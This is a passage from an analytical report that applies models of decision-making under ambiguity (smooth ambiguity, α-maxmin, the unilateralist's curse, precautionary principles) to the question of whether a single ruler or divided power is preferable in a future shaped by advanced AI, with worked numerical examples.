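α-maxmin ignores everything between the two ends. A chooser may think that 0.45 is a remote possibility and that 0.8 is quite likely to be right, but the rule has no place for that opinion. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, make room for it. Their chooser assigns a weight to each probability assignment, according to how likely she thinks it is to be the right one. She evaluates an option as follows:

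*V*(*f*) = E_μ[ φ( E_*P*[*u*(*f*)] ) ]

She first calculates the option's expected utility under each assignment *P*, which is the inner expectation. She then applies an increasing function φ to each expected utility and averages the results using her second layer of probabilities, μ. Finally, she applies the inverse of φ to this average to get the *certainty equivalent*, the sure value that she finds exactly as good as the option.

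The shape of φ represents her attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, she averages the probabilities into a single probability and maximises ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, or bends downwards, a fall in expected utility hurts her more than an equal rise pleases her. She therefore dislikes options whose expected utility varies a lot from one assignment to another.

Klibanoff and colleagues illustrate this with a manager who gets different probabilities of success from different experts and judges how credible each one is. She might think there is a 20% chance that a certain expert is the best informed. But she knows that this figure is less firmly grounded than a 20% chance in a lottery, and she wants to be more careful with it.

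Their axioms formalise that thought. The chooser maximises expected utility when she faces known odds, and these choices reveal her utility function *u*. She also maximises expected utility when she bets on which probability assignment is right, and these bets reveal her subjective probabilities μ over the assignments and a utility function *v* that may be more cautious than *u*. She treats any ordinary option as a bet of this kind, which pays the option's sure equivalent under whichever assignment turns out to be right. The function φ turns *u* into *v*, and it is concave exactly when she is more risk averse about which assignment is right than about lotteries. A further axiom keeps *u* and *v* the same when her information changes. Economists can then vary her beliefs while keeping her attitude fixed, or the reverse, which the maxmin model does not clearly allow.

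### The running example with two layers

Suppose that the chooser gives equal weight to the two ends of each range. She thinks it equally likely that the right value of *p* is 0.45 or 0.95, and equally likely that the right value of *q* is 0.5 or 0.9. Let φ(*x*) = −exp(−θ*x*), which Klibanoff and colleagues single out as the case of constant ambiguity aversion. A higher θ means more aversion. The certainty equivalent of an option with two equally weighted expected utilities *x*₁ and *x*₂ is then

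−(1/θ) × ln[ ½ exp(−θ*x*₁) + ½ exp(−θ*x*₂) ]

At θ = 0.01, the ruler's two expected values are −10 and 90. The exponentials are 1.105 and 0.407, their average is 0.756, and the certainty equivalent is 28.0. For divided power, with 20 and 52, the exponentials are 0.819 and 0.595, the average is 0.707, and the certainty equivalent is 34.7. Other values of θ give these results:

| θ | Single ruler | Divided power |
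|---|---|---|
| 0 (neutral) | 40.0 | 36.0 |
| 0.001 | 38.8 | 35.9 |
| 0.0036 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| 0.01 | 28.0 | 34.7 |
| 0.1 | −3.1 | 26.5 |
| 1 | −9.3 | 20.7 |
| No upper limit | −10 | 20 |

The ranking switches near θ = 0.0036. A bet on an urn illustrates how much ambiguity aversion this is. The balls are either all red or all black, the chooser thinks the two cases equally likely, and she wins 100 if she draws red. At θ = 0.0036 she would accept a known 45.5% chance of the same prize instead, and at θ = 0.01 she would accept a known 38% chance. Anyone who would take a known 45% chance over the urn is therefore averse enough to prefer divided power in this example. As with α-maxmin, a modest dislike of ambiguity is enough because the ruler's lead at the midpoints is only 4 points.

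The bottom row of the table gives the maxmin values. As θ grows, exp(−θ*x*) becomes so much larger for the lowest expected utility than for any other that it dominates the average, and the weights stop mattering. Even if the chooser put only a 1% weight on *p* = 0.45, the ruler's certainty equivalent would eventually fall to −10. Klibanoff and colleagues describe maxmin expected utility as this limiting case of their model, in which ambiguity aversion is infinite. A chooser who follows maxmin over a given set behaves as if she has opinions about which assignments are more likely but is too averse to ambiguity to use them.

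The same limit creates a difficulty when the stakes are this large. With the exponential φ, multiplying every utility by 100 has the same effect as multiplying θ by 100. Suppose that someone's behaviour in small gambles fits θ = 0.01 and that the long-term future is worth 100 times as much on the same scale. She should then rank the arrangements as in the row for θ = 1, which is nearly maxmin. *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (2019) relies on this property when it treats choosers as essentially maxmin once the curvature of φ, measured by −φ″/φ′, is large enough.

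It isn't obvious that higher stakes alone should make people more extreme in this way. A chooser could avoid it by using a φ that becomes closer to linear as the stakes grow. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, point out that existing axioms offer little guidance on carrying ambiguity parameters from one setting to another, and show cases where keeping them fixed is a bad idea. A value of θ taken from small bets is not a good argument for strong caution about a permanent ruler, though there may be other good arguments for it.

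### Epstein's objection

Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, challenged the model with two Ellsberg-style thought experiments. He argued that one of them undermines the model's axioms, and with them the claim that the model separates ambiguity from attitudes toward it.

The vulnerable axiom is that people maximise expected utility when they bet on which probability is right. Suppose the chooser knows there is a 1/3 chance that the right value of *p* is 0.7, and that otherwise it is either 0.45 or 0.95, but has no idea how likely each of these is. This is Ellsberg's three-colour urn with values of *p* in place of colours. She might well prefer a bet on 0.7 to a bet on 0.45, and also prefer a bet on "0.45 or 0.95" to a bet on "0.7 or 0.95". No single assignment of probabilities to the values of *p* fits both preferences. The axiom therefore rules out,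 for bets on probabilities, the same pattern that the model is meant to explain for ordinary bets.

*Three Paradoxes for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, an earlier draft of Epstein (2010), concluded that because the model's foundations were in doubt, it was unclear what behaviour the model predicts and how it differs from models that use a set of probabilities.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, replied that the experiments pose no paradox. They argued that the model handles the choices naturally, that the experiments don't undermine its foundations or its separation of ambiguity from attitude toward it, and that the examples show some of its advantages over maxmin expected utility.

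The preferences in the example do fit the model if the chooser treats the right value of *p* as one more fact about the world. Her second layer then covers the possible chances of 0.45 and 0.95, and a concave φ produces the two preferences above. So the objection doesn't show that the model is incoherent, but it does show that the chooser has to decide at which level to put the second layer. She must treat her guesses at that level as ordinary probabilities, and she may not want to if she is ignorant there too.

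Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, later derived the smooth model from preferences among ordinary options, without requiring bets on which probability is right. They study the special case in which the chooser believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. This assumption suits an urn, since enough draws would reveal the mix. It is harder to apply to the chance that a ruler has good values, because a permanent ruler is a single draw.

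### Who could supply the second layer

Someone who has no reliable probability for a ruler's values may seem even less able to judge how likely each possible probability is to be right. Sunstein's objection to treating every value as equally likely also applies here.

The numbers are sensitive to this choice. At θ = 0.01, divided power was ahead by almost 7 points when the chooser gave equal weight to the two ends of each range. If she spreads her weight evenly over each range, the ruler comes out ahead, by 35.9 to 35.6, and the ranking doesn't switch until θ reaches about 0.011. Both look like natural ways to express ignorance. The ruler also comes out ahead at θ = 0.01 if she keeps to the two ends but gives the ruler's lower end a weight of 40% instead of 50%, leaving the weights for divided power unchanged. The two options tie when that weight is about 43%.

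Defenders of the model can reply that the second layer need not be reliable, because φ allows for its unreliability. Hansen and Miao point out that the exponential version gives the same value as applying the relative-entropy penalty from the previous section to the second layer, with the chooser's own weights as the starting point and 1/θ in place of λ. A low θ therefore means that she trusts her weights. At θ = 0.01, the weight on the ruler's lower end rises from 50% to 73%, while the weight on the lower end for divided power rises only to 58%. She acts as if the ruler's lower end were more likely than her best guess implies, which is close to the mild attitude Ellsberg described.

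This helps with modest doubts about the weights, but it doesn't help a person who has no starting point, because the result still depends on where she begins. Anyone who does supply both layers can average them into a single probability, which is 0.7 in the running example, and a follower of Savage will ask why she doesn't use it. Klibanoff and colleagues would answer that she may reasonably treat a 0.7 she is unsure of more cautiously than one she is sure of. That is defensible, but it doesn't describe someone who can't form a probability at all.

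For that person, α-maxmin is the more honest choice. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) adopts it partly because it uses the set directly, without assigning probabilities or penalties to its members. The drawback is that the evaluation depends only on the two ends of the range, which may be its least plausible values.

People who can't give full second-layer probabilities can often defend rough comparisons. A chooser might say only that the low figure for the ruler is at least as likely to be right as the high one, and that the low figure for divided power has a weight of at most 70%. If θ = 0.01 and all the weight is on the ends of the ranges, these two judgments are enough to rank divided power higher, because the ruler is then worth at most 28.0 and divided power at least 28.6.

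## Whether dividing power insures against bad values

In the running example, divided power is less ambiguous only because of the numbers used. One reason to expect the same of real arrangements is that sharing power looks like insurance. If nobody knows which people have good values, dividing power among them avoids handing it all to someone with bad values. How well this works depends on how the holders' values are related and on what each can do alone.

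### Raiffa's coin

In 1961 Howard Raiffa gave what became the standard example of hedging against ambiguity. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) uses a version with two urns. One holds 49 white and 51 red balls, and the other holds 100 green and yellow balls in an unknown mix. The chooser bets on white, green or yellow, and wins if a ball of that colour comes out of its urn. An ambiguity-averse chooser may well bet on white, because a known 49% chance seems safer than a bet on green, which could have almost no chance of winning.

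Raiffa advises tossing a fair coin, then betting on green if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. If the ball from the unknown urn is green, she wins with heads, and if it is yellow, she wins with tails. Her chance is therefore 50% whatever the mix in the urn, which is better than 49%. Raiffa intended this as a criticism of ambiguity aversion, since anyone with a coin can turn the unknown urn into a known one. But it also shows what an ambiguity-averse person can gain by combining options, which is the idea behind Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion axiom.

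The hedge works only if the chooser sticks to it. Once the coin has landed heads, she holds an ordinary bet on green, which is as ambiguous as ever, and she would like to toss again or go back to white. Kuzmics and colleagues tested this by offering some participants a fourth option, in which a third party tossed the coin after the draw and placed the bet for them. Among participants who had watched two short videos about the coin, 23% of those offered this option still bet on white, compared with 58% of those who could only imagine a coin of their own. The groups had only 56 and 60 people, and the researchers thought of this comparison after seeing the data, but the difference is large and suggests that many people want the hedge if someone else will carry it out.

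The order of events may also matter. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, imagine someone betting on whether the temperature reaches 20°C in Athens or in Beijing, two places she knows little about. If she tosses a coin beforehand to choose the city, her bet is ambiguous either way, and she now has two unfamiliar climates to think about. They argue that only a toss after the weather is settled evens out her chances. Someone who multiplies the probabilities gets the same answer in either order, but many models of ambiguity aversion allow the order to matter.

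### Splitting a donation

Buchak applies the same idea to charity. A donor has $200 and two charities to choose from. Each $100 adds 2 units of good if the charity that receives it is effective and 1 unit if it isn't. Let *a* and *b* be the chances that charities A and B are effective. The expected gain is then:

- 2 + 2*a* if A gets everything
- 2 + 2*b* if B gets everything
- 2 + *a* + *b* if each gets $100

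Splitting a donation between two charities can be strictly best if the donor assigns each charity a range of probabilities, but not if the donor assigns each a single probability, because splitting is then worth the average of giving everything to one charity or the other. Under α-maxmin, where α is the weight on the minimum, an option is worth the midpoint of its expected values minus (2α − 1) times half the width of their range. An ambiguity-averse donor, whose α is above one half, therefore prefers the narrower range between two options with the same midpoint.

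Suppose that the chances *a* and *b* each range from 0.25 to 0.75. Giving everything to one charity has an expected gain between 2.5 and 3.5, which is worth 2.75 at α = 0.75. The value of splitting depends on which pairs of *a* and *b* are reasonable. If the donor knows that *a* and *b* sum to 1, splitting has an expected gain of exactly 3, and she should split. If *a* and *b* could both be 0.25 or both be 0.75, the expected gain from splitting also ranges from 2.5 to 3.5, and she has no reason to split.

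Buchak proves this more generally. Splitting is never better than both alternatives, at any α, unless the two chances constrain each other. When they do, an ambiguity-averse donor can gain from splitting even if one charity looks slightly worse. In the example, B's chance could be 0.2 lower throughout and splitting would still be worth 2.8, more than A's 2.75.

This differs from the usual reason for diversifying. Someone who dislikes risk gains from splitting whenever the two charities might not succeed or fail together, even if she knows all the odds. For someone who dislikes ambiguity, the gain depends on whether the two charities' *probabilities* of success can be at their worst together. They might not be if, for instance, the best case for each charity rests on a scientific model that contradicts the other's.

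The donor's best choice also depends on what others have already given. If most people have given to A, an ambiguity-averse donor might give her whole $200 to B to hedge everyone's combined donations.

### Two candidate rulers

Buchak doesn't discuss rulers, so the extension to them is this report's own. Take two candidates, each worth 100 if good and −100 if bad, and each with a 0.3 to 0.7 chance of being good. Each alone has an expected value between −40 and 40. Suppose for now that if they share power equally, the result is the average of what each would have done alone. Sharing is then worth 100 if both are good, 0 if only one is, and −100 if neither is.

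| What the chooser knows | Lowest expected value, either ruler alone | Lowest expected value, sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of them is good | −40 | 0 |
| Their chances add up to at least 0.8 | −40 | −20 |
| Nothing that stops both chances from being 0.3 | −40 | −40 |

In the first row, sharing guarantees 0 whichever candidate is the good one. This is the same hedge as Raiffa's coin, with candidates in place of colours. In the last row, sharing provides no hedge under maxmin expected utility, because the least favourable probabilities for one ruler are also the least favourable for the pair. Even a thousand rulers sharing power would have a minimum expected utility of −40 if all their chances of being good could be 0.3 at once.

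The first row might describe the leaders of two opposed creeds, if one of the creeds has to be right. That is hard to know, because both creeds could be wrong, or the leader of the right one could be insincere. More familiar doubts about rulers tend to apply to both candidates. If power corrupts, it probably corrupts both, and if the contest for power attracts the wrong people, both are suspect because both entered it. Two rulers who rely on similar AI advisers might also go wrong in similar ways. The last row also covers a chooser who has no idea how the chances are related, because she can't exclude the pair in which both are low.

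### What changes under other models

The smooth ambiguity model values sharing somewhat higher than one ruler even in the last row. Suppose each candidate's chance is independently either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability. One ruler has an expected value of −40 or 40. Sharing has an expected value of −40 only a quarter of the time, when both chances are low, and an expected value of 0 half the time. With the exponential φ from the previous section and θ = 0.01, one ruler is worth about −7.8 and sharing about −4.0.

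The whole gain from dividing power here comes from the fact that two low chances together are less likely than one, which maxmin does not take into account. With ten unrelated holders, the value rises to about −0.8. But the gain is smaller if the holders' chances are related. Suppose there is an even chance that some common cause, such as the effect of power on character, makes everyone's chance 0.3 or everyone's 0.7, and that otherwise the chances are unrelated. Sharing power among a very large number of people is then worth about −4.0, no more than sharing it between two unrelated holders. So past a certain point, finding holders who differ from each other matters more than finding more of them.

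Akita and Nakamura's own model can even favour the single ruler. Their chooser dislikes having more ambiguous facts to worry about. She can narrow a range of probabilities by thinking about it, but the effort lowers her payoff. Suppose that studying a candidate takes 5 points off her payoff and narrows his range to between 0.4 and 0.6. With one ruler, studying him raises the minimum from −40 to −20, for a total of −25 after the 5 points are subtracted. With two rulers sharing power, she has to study both to reach −20, which makes the total −30. Studying only one gives −35. These numbers are invented, but a country can examine one candidate's past more thoroughly than it can examine the pasts of ten.

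### Drawing lots instead of sharing

A further problem with relying on the average is that it gives no reason to prefer shared power to a single ruler chosen by lot, if a coin toss hedges as well as Raiffa thought. Suppose exactly one of the two candidates is good, and the chooser tosses a coin to pick a single ruler. She then has a known 50% chance of 100 and a known 50% chance of −100. This gamble is worth 0, the same as sharing power, because the utilities already include any proper caution about known odds.

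She might object that tossing a coin is no hedge. According to Akita and Nakamura, that depends on whether the candidates' values are settled before the toss. The toss evens out the chances if they are, but it provides no hedge if the experience of ruling will shape them, because the toss then comes first. She might also object that once the coin has landed, everyone lives under a ruler whose lowest expected value is −40 and can't toss again. Sharing power at least remains a hedge after the decision.

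These advantages are fairly small, though, and averaging can't explain the numbers in the running example. If two rulers from that example shared power and produced the average, and both of their chances could be 0.45 at once, the lowest expected value would be −10, the same as for one of them. The running example puts the lowest expected value of divided power at 20, so it assumes that divided power does something better than average its members' values, perhaps by stopping the bad ones from acting.

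### Vetoes and weapons

Under a veto, a harmful act goes ahead only if every holder agrees to it. Weapons that any holder can use alone are the opposite extreme. Suppose there are ten holders, each with the same chance *r* of being ruinous, where *r* is between 0.01 and 0.20. If these chances are independent, the chance that all ten are ruinous is *r*¹⁰, and the chance that at least one is ruinous is 1 − (1 − *r*)¹⁰.

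| Chance of ruin | Holders unrelated | Holders all alike |
|---|---|---|
| One of them rules alone | 0.01 to 0.20 | 0.01 to 0.20 |
| Ten holders, and all must agree | at most 0.0000001 | 0.01 to 0.20 |
| Ten holders, and any one can act | 0.10 to 0.89 | 0.01 to 0.20 |

Dividing power removes nearly all of the danger and ambiguity if each holder has a veto, but it increases both if each holder has weapons they can use alone. The range is 0.19 wide for one ruler and about 0.80 wide for ten armed holders. An ambiguity-averse person should therefore be more opposed to dividing power among armed holders than someone who goes by midpoints.

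The effect is large enough to reverse the result of the running example. Suppose divided power breaks down if and only if one of ten such holders uses a weapon. The chance *q* that divided power holds then ranges from 0.11 to 0.90 instead of 0.5 to 0.9. Its lowest expected value drops from 20 to about −11, slightly below the ruler's −10. If the weapon leaves everyone at −100 instead of −20, the lowest expected value drops to −83.

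Whether diversity among the holders of power is good depends on what each can do alone. When each holder has a veto, people are protected only if the holders differ, because ten holders who all want the same terrible thing will not veto it. When any one holder can cause ruin, similar holders are safer, because ten with the same values are no more dangerous than one.

Most real arrangements would include some actions that need everyone's consent and some that one holder of power could take alone. Rewriting a shared constitution might need everyone's consent, while any holder could release a pathogen alone. How many harms a single holder could cause depends partly on whether AI-based weapons favour attack over defence. If every holder can veto collective action, a holder who is building a weapon can also veto the response to it.

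Vetoes also block good acts. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can stop a resolution that the rest support. The arithmetic is the same as for weapons. If each of ten veto holders has a 0.01 to 0.20 chance of refusing something beneficial, the chance that it fails is between 0.10 and 0.89. Vetoes are therefore good insurance when the status quo is tolerable, but not when people need to change it quickly.

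### The unilateralist's curse

In their main argument, Bostrom and colleagues suppose that several people, all of whom want only the common good, can each take some step that affects everyone. Each person acts if her own estimate of the step's value is positive. Some estimates will be too high and others too low. A harmful step will go ahead if even the most optimistic person alone wrongly judges it beneficial, and the highest estimate is likely to be higher when more people are involved. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

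One of their historical cases is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 for sport. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

In their model the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value of the step is −1, one person wrongly judges it to be positive about 16% of the time. With four people who can act alone, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. The same assumptions give the following results for five people under different rules, first for a step worth −1 and then for a step worth 1:

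| Who decides | Harmful step goes ahead | Beneficial step fails to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five can act | 58% | 0.01% |
| One person decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| A majority decides | 3% | 3% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

The unilateralist's curse is an argument against letting many people act alone, and putting one person in charge is one remedy because it removes the group's bias towards action. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly rule that only the tallest person may decide. But a majority vote is much better than either a single ruler or many people acting alone, because the voters' errors tend to cancel out. This is probably the strongest case for dividing power to protect against honest mistakes, although it relies on the voters making their mistakes independently and on the losers accepting the result.

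Besides voting, people can share their evidence, or each person can allow for the fact that her action matters only if everyone else has declined to act. In a version of the model where the true values of such steps are spread around zero, each of two people should act only if her estimate is at least 0.54, and each of four only if it is at least 1. All of these remedies depend on people meaning well. Bostrom and colleagues address their "principle of conformity" to those acting out of concern for the common good. A holder with bad values has no reason to follow it, and only something that physically prevents the act can stop such a holder. Bostrom and colleagues mention a nation that wants a vote on a shared climate project but intends to go ahead whatever the result.

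Bostrom and colleagues also raise a serious objection to their own view, which is that much of what people now count as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who devised the urns and also leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, when most colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong. They reply that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse made up for too little independent action. A critical essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, cites their admission that history doesn't clearly support the principle.

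The historical objection has some force for leaks, inventions and heresies, where the world could absorb the mistakes. It has much less force for weapons that could destroy a society, because the record of benefits from mavericks comes only from societies that survived them.

### How value depends on the share of power in good hands

Averaging, vetoes and weapons can all be described with one question. If a share *s* of all power belongs to people with good values, how good is the future? Averaging means that value rises in a straight line, from −100 when *s* is 0 to 100 when *s* is 1. With vetoes over harmful acts, value rises sharply as soon as good people hold any power at all. With weapons that anyone can use, value stays low until good people hold all of it. Between these extremes are smoother curves:

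| Share in good hands | Straight line: 200*s* − 100 | Rising ever more slowly: 200√*s* − 100 | Rising ever faster: 200*s*² − 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| 0.1 | −80 | −37 | −98 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 41 | −50 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Suppose that one person in ten has good values and that rulers are drawn at random from the population. A single ruler has a 10% chance of being good, so the expected value is −80 on every curve. If a very large number of people share power, about a tenth of it will almost certainly be in good hands. The average share in good hands is the same in both cases, and dividing power only removes the extremes. This leaves the expected value unchanged on the straight line, raises it from −80 to −37 if value rises ever more slowly as that share grows, and lowers it if value rises ever faster.

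The shape of the curve also affects the value of dividing power between the two candidates. Suppose each has a 0.3 chance of being good, independently of the other. On the straight line, sharing was worth −40, the same as either ruler alone. It is worth about −23 on the second curve and about −61 on the third. These results use known odds, so they do not depend on ambiguity aversion. If value does rise more and more slowly, even a follower of Savage should want power divided.

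*Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 Forethought essay on how good the long-term future could be, gives one reason why dividing power might insure against bad values: people with different moral views can trade. Suppose most people want a comfortable version of ordinary life, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible throughout the universe. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and both would get nearly everything they want. A minority with good values might also offer others a little in return for avoiding harms they don't care about, such as the mistreatment of digital minds. In these cases, a group with a tenth of the power can secure far more than a tenth of the value.

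Trade of this kind requires at least one participant with good values, so Forethought lists concentrated power among the main obstacles to it. If one person in a thousand has the right moral view, a random group of ten includes such a person about 1% of the time, and a random group of 10,000 almost always does. By this reasoning, dividing power among a handful of people would be nearly as bad as having a single ruler.

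Forethought is much less hopeful when the right moral view and its rivals all hold that twice the resources are worth twice as much, without limit. People with different views will then each want to use everything in their own way, and will have little to offer each other. The essay compares them to two believers who both value worship but worship different gods. Each might strike a better bargain with an environmentalist. For views like these, the curve is close to a straight line.

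Threats could bend the curve the other way. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless people who do care hand over resources. If terrible things weigh more heavily than good ones, or take fewer resources to produce, Forethought thinks that even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value. A small share of power in bad hands would then do disproportionate damage. The third curve shows a mild version of this, where a tenth of the power in bad hands lowers value from 100 to 62, nearly twice the drop on the straight line. Majority rule does well against honest mistakes, but it could also prevent good trades, because a majority can ban things that matter a lot to a minority and hardly at all to itself.

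Nobody knows which curve is right, and dividing power does not remove this further ambiguity. In the example where one person in ten is good, sharing power among many people is worth −37 on the second curve and −98 on the third. A single ruler is worth −80 on both, because either all the power is in good hands or none of it is, and the curves agree at those two points. Someone who follows maxmin expected utility and considers both curves possible would therefore choose the single ruler. Under α-maxmin, she would do so at any α above about 0.71.

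## Precautionary arguments for and against a single ruler

The formal rules describe how a cautious person chooses, but not when a society ought to be that cautious. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about this, mostly in disputes over environmental policy and constitutions. Many of them think a terrible enough possibility justifies precautions even if nobody can say how likely it is. Permanent rule by a tyrant seems to be such a possibility.

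### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

The American philosopher John Rawls defended maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but only for special circumstances. Sunstein lists the three features that Rawls thought such a situation has:

1. The chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
2. The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
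3. The other options have outcomes that the chooser can hardly accept.

Rawls had in mind people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing their place in it. He thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three features were fully present.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned Rawls's conditions into a precautionary principle for environmental policy. He imagined a choice between an option where you either receive $100 or get shot, and another where you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each result is, the second option is the sensible choice, because the extra $50 matters little and getting shot matters a great deal. Gardiner argued that society should act to avoid the worst case whenever Rawls's conditions hold. He added that the threats must be realistic, so that nobody has to guard against every imaginable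 disaster. In his view, climate change and genetically modified crops both qualified.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes the claim that the precautionary principle matches people's intuitions about clear cases, and argues that a handful of practices from navigation match them better. If that is right, being careful about rulers would mean adopting many specific safeguards that no single rule covers.

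### Whether the conditions hold for a ruler

The first condition holds only in part, since the chooser in the running example can put a range on the ruler's chance of good values. Sunstein thinks such bounded uncertainty is much more common than the pure kind, although he adds that exotic cases do arise and that we are living with some of them. He also notices a tension in Gardiner's principle, because dismissing an outcome as unrealistic already requires a rough judgement of its probability. Someone who calls tyranny a credible threat but a ruinous war under divided power far-fetched is roughly judging the probability of both.

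The possibility of a permanent tyrant clearly satisfies the third condition. But this supports divided power only if divided power has no unacceptable outcomes itself. People disagree about how likely a devastating war between rival powers would be with advanced AI. If divided power could realistically end in such a war, both arrangements have unacceptable outcomes, and Gardiner's principle favours neither.

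The second condition is the hardest to meet. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the minimum that maximin guarantees must be acceptable. The worst outcome of divided power, −20, is hardly acceptable. The chooser must also care very little about doing better than this minimum, yet divided power is worth 60 if it holds and a good ruler is worth 100.

A defender of divided power might reply that a good ruler could achieve little that a free society couldn't. Suppose a good ruler is therefore also worth 60. The ruler's expected value then ranges from −28 to 52, while that of divided power still ranges from 20 to 52. The midpoints are 12 for the ruler and 36 for divided power, so even a chooser who is neutral about ambiguity would pick divided power. So when the second condition comes close to holding, the precautionary principle is hardly needed.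 Sunstein calls this the objection from triviality, because people should of course remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe if they give up almost nothing by doing so.

Another defense of the second condition is that some losses are so bad that no gain could make up for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this reading to Aldred. On this reading, no finite number can represent how bad a terrible ruler would be, so even a tiny reduction in the chance of tyranny is worth any amount of ordinary good. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proves results for two plausible versions of the principle that illustrate how hard it is to combine precaution with *any* trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Few people would accept a ban on such trade-offs. Every country with an army, for example, accepts some risk of a coup in return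 for protection.

### What it costs to avoid the worst case

Some of Rawls's critics said that only an infinitely risk-averse person would use maximin. Sunstein thinks they are mistaken, because their objection assumes that the chooser can assign probabilities to the outcomes. He accepts that the objection has some force when the uncertainty is bounded. For example, if people know that the chance of a disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, an unqualified maximin rule would still require them to put avoiding it first.

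Sunstein's own objections are that avoiding one worst case can mean giving up large benefits, including what he calls "miracles", and can create new dangers whose probabilities are just as unknown. Keeping everyone at home indefinitely would remove the worst case of a pandemic, but few people would want that without knowing more about the odds. He thinks Gardiner's example of genetically modified crops now looks badly out of date, as does the political theorist Jon Elster's use of nuclear power as a case for maximin.

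A society that rules out a single ruler gives up the chance of a very good one, and it leaves several parties with powerful AI and reasons to distrust one another. It would also have to pay for enforcement, which might mean inspecting every large data centre in the world indefinitely. Sunstein describes a society that faces many potential catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other extremely bad hazards that are up to 90% likely. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on the first group and have nothing left for the second.

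He suggests asking instead how much worse the worst case of one option is than that of the other, and what people would have to give up to avoid it. People can often answer both questions without knowing any probabilities. He compares an option with outcomes of 10 and −5 to one with outcomes of 15 and −6. Maximin favours the first, but this makes sense only if the difference between −5 and −6 matters a great deal compared with the difference between 10 and 15.

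In the running example, the worst outcome under divided power is 80 points better than the worst under a single ruler, while the best outcome under the ruler is 40 points better than the best under divided power. This favours divided power, unless its breakdown would be as bad as a bad ruler. In that case the downsides are roughly equal, and Sunstein recommends the option with the much better upside. A chooser who thinks 40 points is a large enough difference should then pick the ruler.

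Sunstein also mentions experiments in which people decided how a society should distribute its goods. Most wanted the highest average, provided that nobody fell below a decent minimum. He finds a similar attitude plausible for precautions. In the running example, a floor of 0 on expected value excludes the ruler, whose expected value might be −10, and leaves divided power. A floor of −15 admits both, and the ruler then wins because its midpoint is higher, at 40 compared with 36. This compromise is attractive, but someone has to choose the floor, and that choice determines which option wins.

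### Supposing every man a knave

Constitution-makers have long faced a similar problem. In the eighteenth century, the Scottish philosopher David Hume advised that in designing a government "every man ought to be supposed a knave", with no aim except private interest, though he did not mean that everyone is one. In *Precautionary Constitutionalism*, Vermeule gives two reasons why this supposition might still be useful. First, bad officials may do more harm than good officials do good. This reason applies even when the odds are known. At the midpoints of the running example, divided power becomes the better choice if the value of a bad ruler is lowered from −100 to below about −113. Second, designers may have no justified estimate of how many knaves there are. They might then do best to plan as if everyone were a knave, which Vermeule calls maximin constitutionalism.

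Hume's maxim seems to condemn a single ruler, since a knave with permanent and unchecked power is about the worst thing a constitution could produce. But a designer who follows the maxim must also suppose that everyone who shares divided power is a knave. Whether divided power lasts then depends on whether knaves will restrain each other. James Madison, who helped draft the US Constitution, hoped they would if the design made "ambition" counteract "ambition". This hope has some basis when each party needs the others' consent to act. It also assumes that the parties are self-interested, as Hume's knaves are, because a zealot might start a war that he expects to die in, while a self-interested knave wouldn't.

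During the debates over the US Constitution, opponents of a strong national government wanted even stricter precautions. One of them, writing as Brutus, argued that people should never authorise rulers to do anything that would injure the people if done. As Vermeule points out, this ignores how likely the injury is. Precautionary arguments also appeared on both sides of the debate over having a single president. Edmund Randolph opposed the office as "the foetus of monarchy", while James Wilson defended it as "the best safeguard against tyranny". Both treated tyranny as the worst case, but they disagreed about whether a single president made it more likely.

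Precaution is most persuasive when a mistake is permanent. According to Plutarch, after the Romans overthrew their kings, the consul Publicola allowed anyone to kill a would-be tyrant without trial, provided the killer proved the victim's guilt afterwards, because a tyrant who succeeded would be too powerful to put on trial. *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* treats decision rules that focus on worst cases as developments of the maxim "Live to fight another day", which favours whichever arrangement lets people choose again later. Divided power usually does, because its holders can still merge their power later, while nobody can undo one ruler's permanent control. The numbers in the running example leave out this advantage, which would exist even if everyone knew the odds.

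### Vermeule's case against constitutional precautions

Vermeule argues in *Optimizing Constitutionalism* that constitution-makers should weigh the dangers on every side instead of guarding against only one. He sorts the objections to precaution into four groups, and each has a counterpart in the choice of ruler.

A precaution may be futile because the people it restrains have the power to ignore it. Alexander Hamilton thought a ban on standing armies in peacetime would fail for this reason, and his evidence was that states had already raised troops when they felt threatened. A treaty that forbids anyone to seize control through AI would have the same problem if the strongest signatory could break it safely.

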